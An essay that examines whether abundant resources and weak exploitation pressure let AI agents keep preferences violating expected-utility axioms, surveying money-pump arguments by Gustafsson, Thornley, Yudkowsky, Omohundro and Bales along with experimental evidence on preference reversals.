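# Whether abundant resources let AI agents keep incoherent preferences

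## The claim that inconsistent agents pay for their inconsistency

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A long-standing argument for the theory is that anyone whose preferences break its rules can end up paying and getting nothing in return. Since 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have predicted from this that capable AI agents will come to behave as the theory prescribes, because agents that don't will keep losing things they value. But an agent might keep its inconsistent preferences indefinitely if the losses are small compared with its resources and nobody is trying to cause them.

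The usual example is a circular preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic will give up $500 for one step in rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the academic won't give up $1,000 for two steps, and so prefers C to A.

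The academic starts with contract A. For a $20 bribe the dean swaps it for C, for another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. The academic now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. At each step the academic paid a little for something they preferred, so no single trade looks like the mistake.

### Expected utility and its four axioms

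Take a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, an example from Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected utility theory keeps this way of calculating but replaces the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the coin's odds with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*:

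EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in *s*. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest sum.

The agent needn't calculate this sum explicitly. According to representation theorems, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if it were calculating the sum with some set of utilities and beliefs. One common set of axioms is completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Preferences are coherent if they satisfy all four and incoherent otherwise.

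Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare an apple and an orange violates it. This differs from indifference, because if you are indifferent between two fruits, adding a penny to one makes you prefer it, whereas someone who can't compare them may still be unable to after the penny is added. Many philosophers don't consider such gaps irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

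Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The academic with three contracts violates it, but preferences can also violate it without forming a full cycle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. The drinker is therefore indifferent within each pair, but can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

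Independence says that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. The best-known violation is the Allais paradox. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a slightly simplified version. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin flip in front, where one side of the coin means you get nothing. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m), and doubling both sides gives U($1m) < 0.9 × U($5m), which contradicts the first. Yudkowsky shows how someone with these preferences can lose money. Before the coin flip, they pay a penny to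 switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million gamble. If the flip doesn't leave them with nothing, they pay another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million.

Continuity rules out stakes so extreme that no probability can offset them. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C should be better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough. Bales's example of a violation is an AI system that cares about wellbeing and counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay the same price to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. That may be strange, but each payment does remove a risk the system cares about, so the case against violating continuity is weaker than the other three.

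### Exploitable and exploited

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Gustafsson adds that the agent must know in advance what offers are coming, since losing to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show irrationality. The dean's scheme doesn't meet this condition, because an academic who foresaw the whole sequence could stop partway. Philosophers have had to build more elaborate pumps to solve this problem.

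Yudkowsky puts the same idea in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Suppose a trader starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had made no trades, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. She did badly however she values apples against oranges, provided she likes apples at all.

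Her three trades could have been with three strangers who knew nothing of each other, so she could lose money this way without a swindler. But she loses it only if the trades are offered to her. An agent is exploitable if a money pump against it exists, but it is exploited only if someone or something runs the pump. If the academic's dean is honest, she keeps the $60 even though her preferences are just as circular.

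Bales argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation is worth nothing. For the exploitation to become real, other agents will probably have to know about an agent's inconsistent preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to. For example, if an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them.

Circumstances can also act as a money pump, without anyone exploiting the agent. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person keeps driving around the Bay Area, wasting time and fuel to no one's benefit. Omohundro's other example is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival, attacked it for hours, and came back every day for a month. The bird had a false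 belief rather than a circular preference, but the example does show that an agent can suffer losses without an exploiter. Bales accepts that events can cause the same losses as an exploiter. He thinks this gives an agent reason to fix only the inconsistencies that events are likely to expose, whereas an adversary could search for any of them.

### The argument about AI

Steve Omohundro, who ran a company working on self-improving software, applied the argument to AI in two papers. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement drives systems toward the design that expected utility theory describes. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of almost any kind will share certain drives.

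The founders of the theory started from axioms and asked readers to accept them as rational. In the Singularity Summit talk, Omohundro pointed out that this is little help in predicting a machine, since an AI system that evolved in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey them. Showing that a system loses something by breaking the axioms is a stronger argument, so he restated them as a list of "vulnerabilities", or ways for a system to use up space, time, matter or energy and get nothing it values in return. Yudkowsky's version relies less on machines that rewrite themselves. He also concludes more cautiously that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that a powerful machine that never visibly wastes what it values will look to humans as if it had consistent utilities.

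Bales reconstructs the core of the argument as two claims, that violations of the axioms make an agent exploitable and that advanced AI will not be exploitable. The second claim runs together several things that could fail separately. Spelled out, the premises are:

1. Incoherent agents are exploitable.
2. Exploitable agents will suffer losses, because someone or something will run the pump.
3. The losses are large enough to matter.
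4. Something (the agent itself, its makers, or competition) removes agents that suffer such losses, either by repairing them or by replacing them.

If all four premises hold, the capable AI agents that remain will be coherent, and by the representation theorems they will behave as expected-utility maximizers. Only premise 1 rests on logic and theory. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Omohundro's paper, objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximizer. The objection seems right, and premises 2 to 4 are meant to supply the missing step with claims about how the world works.

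Abundant resources do not affect premise 1. A billionaire with circular preferences is as exploitable as a poor person with the same preferences. Gustafsson says explicitly that his arguments concern what rationality requires, and that it is irrelevant to this whether anyone is likely to meet a money pump. He does not try to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. One could therefore accept every money-pump argument in his book and still expect a rich agent to keep its circular preferences permanently.

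Premise 2, that losses will occur, depends mostly on which other agents are present and what they know. Wealth alone neither causes nor prevents a money pump. If anything, it gives exploiters more reason to look for one, so the argument that wealthy agents can comfortably keep incoherent preferences must also assume that nobody is looking.

Abundance most weakens premise 3, about the size of the losses. The academic's $60 is 1.2% of a $5,000 salary. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, circular preferences among pizza toppings, the loss is a penny. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that, among other conditions for any change, the realistic loss has to be big enough for the agent to treat the problem as a priority. The page concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that for all anyone knows it is often too weak to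 matter.

But the cycle of trades has no natural end, so the dean can go round it a hundred times. Gustafsson also constructs a money pump in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the outset for something it could have kept for free. This pump assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves by the same small sum. So a large fortune protects an agent only if something also limits how often the pump runs or how much the agent pays each time.

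The effect on premise 4, that something removes the losers, is harder to judge. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro argued that any system able to model and improve itself will want to find and remove its vulnerabilities. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, adds two qualifications. Economic competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. A self-improving AI would consider all possible weaknesses, but it would have an incentive to remove them only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". A rich agent has less need to fix a weakness that causes small losses, but it also has more resources for fixing it. Its decision should depend on how the resources the repair would take compare with the total loss it would prevent, and wealth alone determines neither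 amount. The effect of wealth on competition is simpler, since an agent with large reserves can survive losses that would eliminate a poor one.

### Incoherence and waste

Much of the evidence on whether costly habits survive comes from business firms, and most of it is about inefficiency, which is different from incoherence. Suppose a manager likes short days and a quiet office, and consistently gives up some of the firm's profit to get them. The shareholders lose money, but the manager is quite effective at getting what they want. The manager's preferences can satisfy all four axioms, and if they do, no money pump exists against the manager.

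A group can have circular preferences even when each of its members is consistent. In an example from Bales, a board of three directors chooses among plans X, Y and Z by majority vote. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. If every change of plan costs money, the board can keep paying to switch and end up back at the plan it started with. But if plan Z never reaches the agenda, the board picks X over Y, sticks with it, and wastes no money.

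Incoherence sometimes shows up as waste. AI Impacts imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views on everything, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. Its accounts would show high costs, but not whether they came from disagreement over strategy or from managers leaving work early.

A rival can undercut a company with high costs whatever the reason for those costs. So if firms with costs well above the best in their industry survive for decades, a firm that lost the same share of its resources through incoherence would probably survive the same competition too. Studies of inefficiency, and of organizational slack (resources beyond what an organization needs to keep its members and survive), can therefore indicate how much excess cost a firm can bear and still survive competition. They can't show that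 any of that cost came from incoherence, because a firm that spends 20% more than it needs to may still have managers with transitive preferences.

Bales's example of company boards bears more directly on incoherence. Boards work in a ruthless commercial environment, yet many still decide by majority vote, which is well known to allow cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. He infers that being exploitable in this way does little harm in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns boards that could form cyclic preferences, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a board actually forms them.

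The two kinds of loss also grow differently. A manager wants only so much ease, so the waste levels off, but someone running a money pump has every reason to continue, so the agent's losses can keep growing. A market's tolerance for lazy managers is therefore a fair guide to its tolerance for incoherent agents only where something, such as a lack of exploiters, limits the agents' losses.

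## What money-pump arguments prove

The argument about AI starts from the premise that incoherent agents can be exploited. To support this premise, philosophers have had to build a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### Circular preferences

The dean in Gustafsson's story took three bribes, but one is enough to exploit the academic. Suppose the dean offers to replace contract A (full professor, $5,000) with C (assistant professor, $6,000) for free, then C with B (associate professor, $5,500) for free, and finally B with A for $20. The academic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and $20 is too little to change any of these preferences. If they consider each offer in isolation, they accept all three and end up back with contract A, but with $20 less.

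An academic who knows the whole sequence in advance can do better by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back from it. At the last offer they would pay $20 to swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would leave them with A less $20, while refusing it would leave them with C. They prefer C, so they will refuse. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, and they take C. That trade is harmless because they know they will refuse the next one, so the dean gets nothing.

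Wlodek Rabinowicz avoided this problem in 2000. In his version, the dean repeats any offer that the academic refuses, up to three offers in all. In the last round, the academic accepts any offer, because every swap is to something they prefer. Reasoning backwards from there, they see that refusing the first offer leads to B and accepting it leads to A less $20, so they accept, and then make the other two trades. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out a weakness in this argument. If accepting the first offer is the rational choice, an academic who refuses it has already made a mistake, and it is unclear why they should trust themselves to choose rationally after that.

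Their own pump avoids the problem by putting the payment first. The academic again starts with contract A, and accepting any offer ends the bargaining.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | The academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and hear no more offers | A, less $20 | offer 2, and so B | pays |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | offer 3, and so C | would accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | would accept |

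The academic reasons from the bottom row up. At offer 3 they would take C, which they prefer to A. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept offer 2. That means refusing offer 1 would lead to B, and they prefer keeping A to getting B, even after paying $20. So they accept offer 1 and pay the dean to go away, keeping a contract they could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

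This argument no longer depends on how people behave after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. An academic who refused it would have made no mistake, so they could still trust their own judgment. If it were also rational to refuse offer 2, they would expect to take C at offer 3. But they prefer B to C, so they would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would then leave them with B, when they would rather have paid $20 for A. So refusing offer 1 would not be rational after all.

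The million-dollar pump works the same way but uses about 100 million offers. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to an opening offer of A for $1,000,000.02. The dean has to make only the opening offer, provided the academic believes the rest would follow.

The academic could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. They would keep contract A and lose nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that this means turning down C at offer 3 while preferring it to A, only because of a plan that no longer serves any purpose. He holds that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. He also considers an academic who adopts new preferences to avoid the loss. This works, but the academic has to give up the circular preferences, so Gustafsson counts it as a success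 for the argument. Both replies seem right about rationality, but an academic who sticks to the plan still avoids losing the $20.

Preferences can break transitivity without forming a circle, as with a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar but prefers three lumps to one. Small prices turn these preferences into a circle. If the drinker would pay more than 2 cents for a difference they can taste, they prefer three lumps for 2 cents to one lump for free. They prefer one lump for free to two lumps for 1 cent, because the cups taste the same to them and the first is cheaper. For the same reason, they prefer two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents. The upfront pump then works on them too. Gustafsson assumes here that any difference in price breaks a tie and that anyone with a strict preference will pay at least a tiny amount to satisfy it.

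### Incomplete preferences

An agent that can't compare two things is harder to exploit. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't if a dollar is added to or taken from either side. Suppose this person owns the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then to give the egg back in exchange for the album and $1. The owner has no preference against either swap, so they may accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less. But they may equally well stop after one swap or make none, whereas the academic's preferences forced the payment.

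Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor exploitation scheme. He thinks the owner should refuse the first swap as a precaution, since it can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg and might lead to the egg less a dollar. He then builds a pump that uses this precaution against them. Applied to the egg and the album, it consists of four offers:

1. Pay $1, keep the egg and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg and hear no more offers.
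3. Swap the egg for the album and hear no more offers.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1, or else keep the egg.

The owner might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave them with the album less $1, which is worse than the album they could have had, and it can't leave them with anything they prefer to the album. They would therefore accept offer 3 as a precaution. Offer 2 would then be a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again they might choose either. So refusing offer 1 might cost them $2 and can't get them anything they prefer to the egg less $1, and they pay the $1 as a precaution.

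This pump forces a payment only from an owner who can't rely on their own later choices. In 2023 Thornley proposed a policy of never choosing anything you like less than something you have already turned down, which makes those later choices reliable. An owner who follows it and has refused to pay $1 won't then pay $2. If they have refused the album, they won't take the album with a $1 charge. They end up with the egg or the album and pay nothing.

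Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now must choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y. The policy could rule out Y only if Y were worse than X. Since Z is worse than Y, transitivity means Z would be worse than X too. An agent that knew these offers were coming would therefore have taken X.

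Gustafsson's book, published a year earlier, discusses a very similar policy of following a plan unless you come to prefer not to. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this, his pump for completeness would fail, but he doubts that it does. By offer 4 the free album is gone, and the owner doesn't prefer the egg to the album less $1, so it is hard to see why taking the album would be irrational. That is a fair point, but it shows only that the policy is optional, and an AI agent that follows the policy is safe from the pump whether or not rationality requires it.

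Thornley concluded more broadly that there are no coherence theorems. Writers on AI had often cited theorems as showing that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. But the representation theorems only connect axioms about preferences to expected utility, and don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, stating roughly that a policy is not strictly dominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, though it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms are liable to pursue dominated strategies, but they rest on assumptions that one can reject.

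Yudkowsky replied that he could fill the gap himself. He would establish transitivity by charging the agent a penny for each trade around a circle of preferences. For completeness, he would take any two goods the agent couldn't compare and swap them in whichever direction made the money pump work, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He would then rely on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only circular preferences, not every violation of transitivity, and that an agent following his policy would object to the swaps. The theorem also assumes completeness, so it can't help prove it.

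Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't maximize expected utility, and still avoids dominated strategies, with a description of what it would do. Thornley said that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, and he described an agent whose preferences are structured like the egg owner's. Yudkowsky's request for a description of behaviour was reasonable, and the egg example can meet it. Among many copies of an AI agent with the owner's preferences, some might swap the egg for the album when the swap is free, while others start with the album and pay $1 to swap it for the egg. No single utility function fits both groups, because it would have to rank the album at least as high as the egg, and the egg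 less $1 at least as high as the album. Yet if every copy follows Thornley's policy, none ends up with less than it could have had.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which came out of a research programme in the summer of 2023, defends Thornley's position at greater length. It presents theorems against John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that agents with such gaps play dominated strategies. Thornley needs the gaps for his proposal to build AI agents that let people shut them down. One commenter on the paper objects that the agent picks one of its incomparable plans at the start and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. This objection gives Yudkowsky's side considerable support. Someone who watched only one copy, and only after it had picked the album, might well take it for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, but they could not have predicted from a utility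 function which copies would pick the album.

### Independence

Yudkowsky's scheme targets people with the Allais preferences, who prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble but reverse that preference when a coin flip comes first. It has the same flaw as the dean's first scheme. Someone who foresees paying to switch back won't pay to switch in the first place.

Gustafsson has a money pump that works even on someone who foresees the offers. In a version with the same sums, a person holds a ticket that is worth nothing if a coin lands tails and gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it lands heads, which is a 45% chance overall. Before the flip, a bookmaker offers to go away for a penny. If they refuse and the coin lands heads, he will offer a certain $1 million in place of the 90% chance. They know they would accept, because they prefer the certainty. Refusing to pay the penny therefore amounts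 to swapping the ticket for a 50% chance of $1 million. They prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to that, even after paying a penny, so they pay. If they had refused both offers, they would have held the same ticket and been a penny richer however the coin landed.

This argument works on people whose preference reverses when the coin flip is added before the choice. But someone also violates the axiom if they prefer the certain million without the coin flip and become indifferent between the options, or unable to compare them, once it is added. To deal with these cases, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity.

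Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and continuity also assume completeness. He himself argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. Thornley infers that if the pump for completeness fails, money pumps have established none of the four axioms. This seems right about the full axioms, but it makes the arguments sound weaker than they are. The pumps against cyclic preferences, outright reversals and the coffee drinker don't assume completeness. The agents that escape mostly have gaps in their preferences, such as one that prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C.

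### Continuity

Gustafsson's example of violating continuity is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar. Suppose this person would pay a penny for the second bar. Then they prefer two bars less a penny to one bar, and one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. So if they face such a gamble, they will pay a penny to get the two bars for certain, whether the risk of death is one in ten or one in a billion. The opposite violation is to pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of some great prize.

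Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because there is no guaranteed loss. The academic paid $20 for a contract they already had, but here paying the penny always removes some risk of death. As that risk shrinks, the trade gets closer to giving money away. Gustafsson still finds it irrational to accept such a trade, though he is less confident than in his other cases. He notes that caring infinitely more about one outcome than another may be exactly what would justify accepting it. He also describes a rule, stochastic leximin, that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and an agent who follows it can't be pumped into a sure loss.

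So the premise that incoherent agents are exploitable is false for continuity. Bales suggests either dropping the axiom, since formal models of agents exist without it, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption that no money pump supports. He doubts that violating it would make an AI system easy to exploit. An adversary might promise the system infinite value for £100, but the system would still have to consider whether the adversary was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere offered a better chance at infinite value.

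### From a norm to a prediction

For Gustafsson's purpose, any loss is enough, however small. Some critics had complained that money pumps need only cause negligible losses, and Gustafsson answers that the exploitation, not the amount lost, signals irrationality. Nobody has to run the pump either. He assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to break a rule of rationality in one possible situation, then rationality forbids those preferences in every situation, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

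The claim that advanced AI agents won't have such preferences is a forecast. To derive it from Gustafsson's conclusion, a defender has to add that advanced AI agents will be rational. If "rational" means obeying every rule that Gustafsson defends, this assumes most of what the defender set out to show. If it means being good at getting what one wants, the academic who stubbornly refuses all three offers is a counterexample. Gustafsson thinks this academic chooses irrationally at offer 3, but they do better by their own preferences than an academic who reasons impeccably and pays $20. If developers or markets favour whichever agent ends up with more, they will favour the stubborn one despite its circular preferences.

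The philosopher Arif Ahmed similarly objects that agents with circular preferences can regulate their choices to avoid exploitation, whether or not that makes them rational. Gustafsson replies that this has no bearing on what rationality requires, though he also constructs a further pump, using lotteries, to exploit such agents. He is likewise untroubled by the empirical finding that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, because he is defending the arguments, not money pumps as a way of making money. Both points are harder to dismiss for someone making a forecast.

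The change of purpose can also help the defender. Gustafsson counts only losses by agents who know the offers in advance, but a forecast has to count every loss, and real agents often don't know what offers are coming. Against such agents, even the crude pumps work again. Thornley came to accept something like this. A commenter had described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to switch to B and another to switch to A. Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would have picked A at the start. But he added that he had recently become less sure that advanced AI agents would know the offers in advance, and that there might be reason after all to expect them to have transitive preferences. He also granted that the most powerful agent anyone builds could well be close to an expected-utility maximizer. He mainly rejects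 the claim that money-pump arguments make a powerful agent likely to become one if it doesn't start out that way.

Bales takes a different view of completeness. He finds it plausible that the philosophers' results carry over to predictions about AI, and suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for AI, but he doesn't argue the point in detail. He would have to explain why an advanced system wouldn't follow Thornley's policy, which requires little beyond remembering what it has turned down.

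A forecast must also account for what the designers want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for building AI systems that violate both completeness and continuity. ("Non-Archimedean" utilities let some outcomes matter infinitely more than others.) It criticizes current alignment methods for collecting data by making people state a preference between every pair of options, even those they find incomparable. If developers took this advice, some advanced AI agents would be incoherent on purpose. Gustafsson's arguments, even if sound, would then show only that the developers had built something irrational.

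The defender's best option is probably to set rationality aside and argue that incoherent agents will lose things they value, so they or their makers will fix the problem. That could be true, but the defender would have to show how often such an agent would lose something and how much. Gustafsson's proofs don't establish this, because they would be just as valid if the agent would lose only one penny in a situation that never arises.

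## Whether an exploitable agent would be exploited or would reform itself

An incoherent agent may never receive the offers that would exploit it, and one that does lose something might respond by fixing its preferences. Bales considers both possibilities in arguing against the prediction that advanced AI will be unexploitable.

### What an exploiter needs

Even someone who knows an agent's inconsistent preferences, controls the goods and wants to exploit the agent may have an easier way to profit. Bales points out that people don't usually exploit each other through inconsistent preferences. Employers use economic power, fraudsters use false information, investors use a better understanding of the stock market, and governments use military threats. These methods also work on perfectly coherent agents, so an agent that repairs its preferences can still be exploited.

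Running a money pump also takes effort. Professional arbitrageurs profit from inconsistent prices, but *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) surveys theories in which their costs can prevent them from eliminating mispricings. Someone collecting pennies from a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings has much less to gain than an arbitrageur does.

This may be why clear cases are hard to find. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* reports that months of on-and-off thought produced no good example of one person trading goods in a circle with another whose preferences are circular. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, think that transparent money pumps in ordinary life are usually confidence tricks. They suspect that people avoid these more by following simple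 rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, than by having consistent preferences. An AI agent with a rule like that could keep its circular preferences and lose very little.

AI systems may be easier targets in one respect, because an adversary might obtain their source code. Bales mentions this possibility, which matters most if AI agents trade with each other, but he doesn't explore it. The code might reveal what a system prefers, but the adversary would still need goods to trade and a reason to exploit the system.

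### Losses without an exploiter

An agent with incoherent preferences can lose resources without anyone setting out to exploit it. Omohundro's driver wastes fuel going round the Bay Area on his own. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an example closer to the work of an AI agent. An assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, which were all that the upgrade added. The gym didn't need to know anything about the bot's preferences, since it could make the same offers to every customer.

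Bales answers that such losses justify only a limited immunity, which fits the bot well. The bot has a reason to weigh money against gym access more consistently, because gyms do make offers like these, but it has no similar reason to fix a circular preference among three minerals it will never own. But for an agent that handles many kinds of decisions, even a limited immunity might have to cover a lot.

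### What it costs to become immune

Bales rejects the opposing view, but first makes the best case he can for it. In this argument, developers will put enormous work into making AI systems capable. They will keep and improve the most capable systems, drop the rest, and use AI to speed up the process. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make it less exploitable. Bales prefers this argument to Omohundro's because it doesn't depend on AI systems modifying themselves, which he isn't sure they will do.

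Bales agrees that the effort would push in this direction, but doubts that it would go all the way. Besides company boards, he points to democracies, which survive international competition even though one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Greater intelligence might even make an agent less coherent. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms while humans violate them in various ways. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between options and has more detailed preferences, so it has more ways to violate the axioms. Bales himself calls these arguments "handwavey", and they show little more than that competence and coherence don't always go together.

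He mainly argues that effort spent on making an AI system obey the axioms could have gone into something else, such as teaching it about finance, which would protect it from better-informed investors. But he concedes in a footnote that this tradeoff might disappear if developers applied enough effort to do everything they wanted. Abundant resources therefore weaken this argument, because a developer who has them can do both.

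Another drawback is the computation required. If an agent describes the world in fine detail, there are too many possible states for it to calculate expected utilities over all of them. Some researchers have concluded that no realistic agent could even behave as if it had done the calculation. Bales thinks this goes too far, since an agent can use a coarser description of the world or settle for an approximation. But a coarser description leaves out things that might matter, and a close approximation still takes computing power.

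The last drawback arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C, so it would see this as paying to make things worse. This assumes that the original cares which outcome occurs, whoever brings it about. An agent that rewrites its own preferences faces much the same problem, because any repair means giving up something it now wants.

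Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He doesn't estimate either, and his conclusion could be wrong for a system that faces many capable adversaries. He puts more weight on a weaker prediction, that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems some way toward expected-utility maximization. He expects them to come closest in situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. For example, a system might be consistent enough that no human could exploit it and still have circular preferences that never come up.

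### Money pumps in the laboratory

Experiments on people give some support to this weaker prediction. Most of them use an inconsistency called preference reversal. Subjects see two bets, one with a high probability of a small prize (the P bet) and one with a low probability of a larger prize (the $ bet). Many people would rather play the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

As Loomes and colleagues describe the experiment in Chu and Chu's *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), subjects whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them had to go through a cycle of trades that lost them money. Subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they kept doing so with new pairs of bets.

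Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices, including some where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results by teaching subjects about money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money from them.

Economists had brought arbitrage into this research before Chu and Chu, notably in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985). Berg and Dickhaut later re-examined existing data with Rietz in *Preference Reversals* and found that people's choices and prices agree better when the payment scheme rewards truthful answers. With such payments, a model in which people have stable preferences but make errors fits the data as well as any model could. If that is right, some people in these experiments had no incoherent preferences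 to reform and only needed a reason to answer carefully.

Loomes and colleagues tested whether ordinary trading has the same effect when nobody runs a pump. They had 175 students bid in repeated auctions for two bets, an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18. In the first round of selling, 49 students preferred to play the £4 bet but asked a higher price for the £18 bet, and 10 did the opposite. In the sixth round, the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total went from 59 to 61. Judged by their buying prices, 49 students were inconsistent in the first round and 53 in the sixth. Students' tendency to ask more for a bet than they would pay for it, which is a different inconsistency, did shrink.

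Their account of how people learn from markets helps explain why some mistakes persist. Suppose a bet is really worth £4 to someone, but they bid £6. If the market price is £5, they overpay and have a reason to bid less next time. At £3, they buy the bet and are glad they did, and at £7, they rightly don't buy it. If the price never falls between £4 and £6, they can make the same mistake in every auction without any sign that something is wrong.

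Together, the experiments suggest that people correct an inconsistency quickly when it costs them money, and may keep it indefinitely when it doesn't. But the laboratory money pumps made the connection easy to see, because subjects lost money within minutes of giving an inconsistent answer. Someone who loses the same amount over several years, in trades with a dozen strangers, might never work out why.

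### Competition among exploiters

Competition among would-be exploiters may protect an agent that never learns. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10,000,000. In a competitive market, they pay the same price for apples as everyone else. But if they believe that only apples from Laibson's farm will work, and he knows this, he can charge them a fortune.

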